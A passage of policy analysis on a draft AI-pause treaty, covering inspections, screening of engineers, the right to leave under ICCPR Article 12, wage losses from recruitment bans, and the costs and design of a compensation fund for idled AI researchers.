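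A report would also have to lead to an inspection. Under the draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors can make up to 20 such visits a year in each state. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a visit to its own territory.

Checks on people also harm some who have done nothing wrong. Suppose inspectors screen 5,000 engineers, of whom 50 are secretly working on restricted research. If the screening flags 80 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent, it will flag 40 guilty engineers and about 250 innocent ones. About six in seven of those flagged would be innocent, and many of them would be foreign-born, because recruiters look for people with ties abroad.

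Scher's catalog also includes more intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces where personal devices are forbidden. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but considers whistleblowing channels a much smaller risk. The number of people monitored could grow well beyond 5,000, because a pause might last decades and the draft also allows inspectors to monitor people in neighboring fields.

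Another drawback of notification is that it could help foreign recruiters, since a register of former frontier engineers would show where each one worked and on what. The draft requires inspectors to pass all the information they receive, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two countries, the largest potential recruiters, would therefore get the full register unless the treaty made an exception for it.

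### The right to leave and lower pay

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), the committee's official interpretation of the article, explains that people may leave for any purpose and for as long as they like, and may choose where to go if that country agrees to admit them. A state can restrict this freedom for reasons such as national security, but only by law and if no less intrusive measure would work. In an example close to the case of AI engineers, the committee says a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold "State secrets".

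A treaty that required states to keep idled engineers at home would almost certainly fail that test. None of the four clauses requires this. A ban on active recruitment restrains governments and leaves engineers free to apply for any job, and a ban on restricted research limits what engineers may do, wherever they live. The risk would come from stretching a clause so that, for example, every member refused visas to everyone on a list of engineers, which would in practice confine those people to their own countries. The committee also sees few, if any, circumstances in which a state could reasonably keep people out of their own country, so a clause could not stop citizens from going home. It regards restrictions based on national origin as a clear violation, which rules out special limits on Chinese-born engineers.

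The covenant does not bind China, which signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, or the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which never joined. Before new exit rules took effect on September 15, Beijing had reportedly stopped some senior AI engineers from traveling abroad for fear that Western companies would poach them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The new rules allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial security. AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) links the new rules partly to concern about technology exports as competition grows. A government that trusted others not to recruit its engineers would have less reason to stop them from leaving, so a clause against recruitment might even protect some engineers' freedom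 to travel.

Engineers could still lose money. Suppose one state would pay up to $900,000 a year for an engineer and another up to $700,000. If both bid, the engineer gets a little over $700,000. If a treaty stops both from recruiting, and the best lawful job at home pays $400,000, the engineer earns about $300,000 less.

Employers have made agreements of this kind before. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies that had promised not to cold-call one another's staff, which is very close to a ban on active recruitment. In 2015 a court approved a settlement in which four of them paid $415 million to about 64,000 workers. Governments could argue that they were preventing a danger rather than saving on wages, but the engineers' loss would be the same. Engineers would lose less under a ban on hiring only for restricted research,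 because employers could still compete to hire them for lawful work.

### What a shared fund would cost

A fund could make up for some of that loss. Scher and colleagues cite the grants to former Soviet weapons scientists as a model for helping researchers whom the treaty puts out of work, but neither Article VIII nor Article IX provides for a fund. A fund that paid 3,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, about 1 percent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, and $30 billion over a ten-year pause. Paying them $400,000 each would cost $1.2 billion a year, and paying $1 million each to only the 300 most critical people would cost $300 million a year.

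Most of the money would go to people who were not about to leave. If 10 percent of the 3,000 would otherwise have taken jobs that worried the treaty's members, and the fund cut that to 5 percent, it would keep 150 people from taking such jobs, at a cost of $20 million a year for each. The net cost would be much lower if recipients worked as inspectors and safety researchers, whom the treaty needs and its members would have to pay anyway.

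Paying only the engineers who had a foreign offer would reward threats to leave. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 had such offers when the fund opened, so that it cost $300 million a year. If a third of the other 2,700 then sought and received one, the bill would rise to $1.2 billion, and foreign recruiters would have had 900 more conversations with engineers because of the fund. A government could also make offers it did not mean to keep, to raise its rivals' costs.

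The fund could avoid this by paying the same amount to everyone who had done a certain kind of work before a fixed date, whether or not they had an offer. The date would have to fall before negotiations began, or companies could move staff into qualifying jobs to collect the money. Recipients would have to work full-time and declare other income, since the Soviet scientists' part-time grants left much of their year unaccounted for. They should also keep the money if they moved to another member state for lawful work. Otherwise the fund would pay people to stay in one country, and an engineer whose US visa had expired could not collect.

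Governments could also make threats. A country with many idled engineers might demand a larger share of the fund by claiming that it could not otherwise stop them from leaving. A fixed payment per person would limit this, since a government would gain nothing by exaggerating the danger. Members would still argue over who should pay. The United States has the most engineers to support, and other countries might reasonably ask why they should subsidize people who were recently among the best paid in the world.
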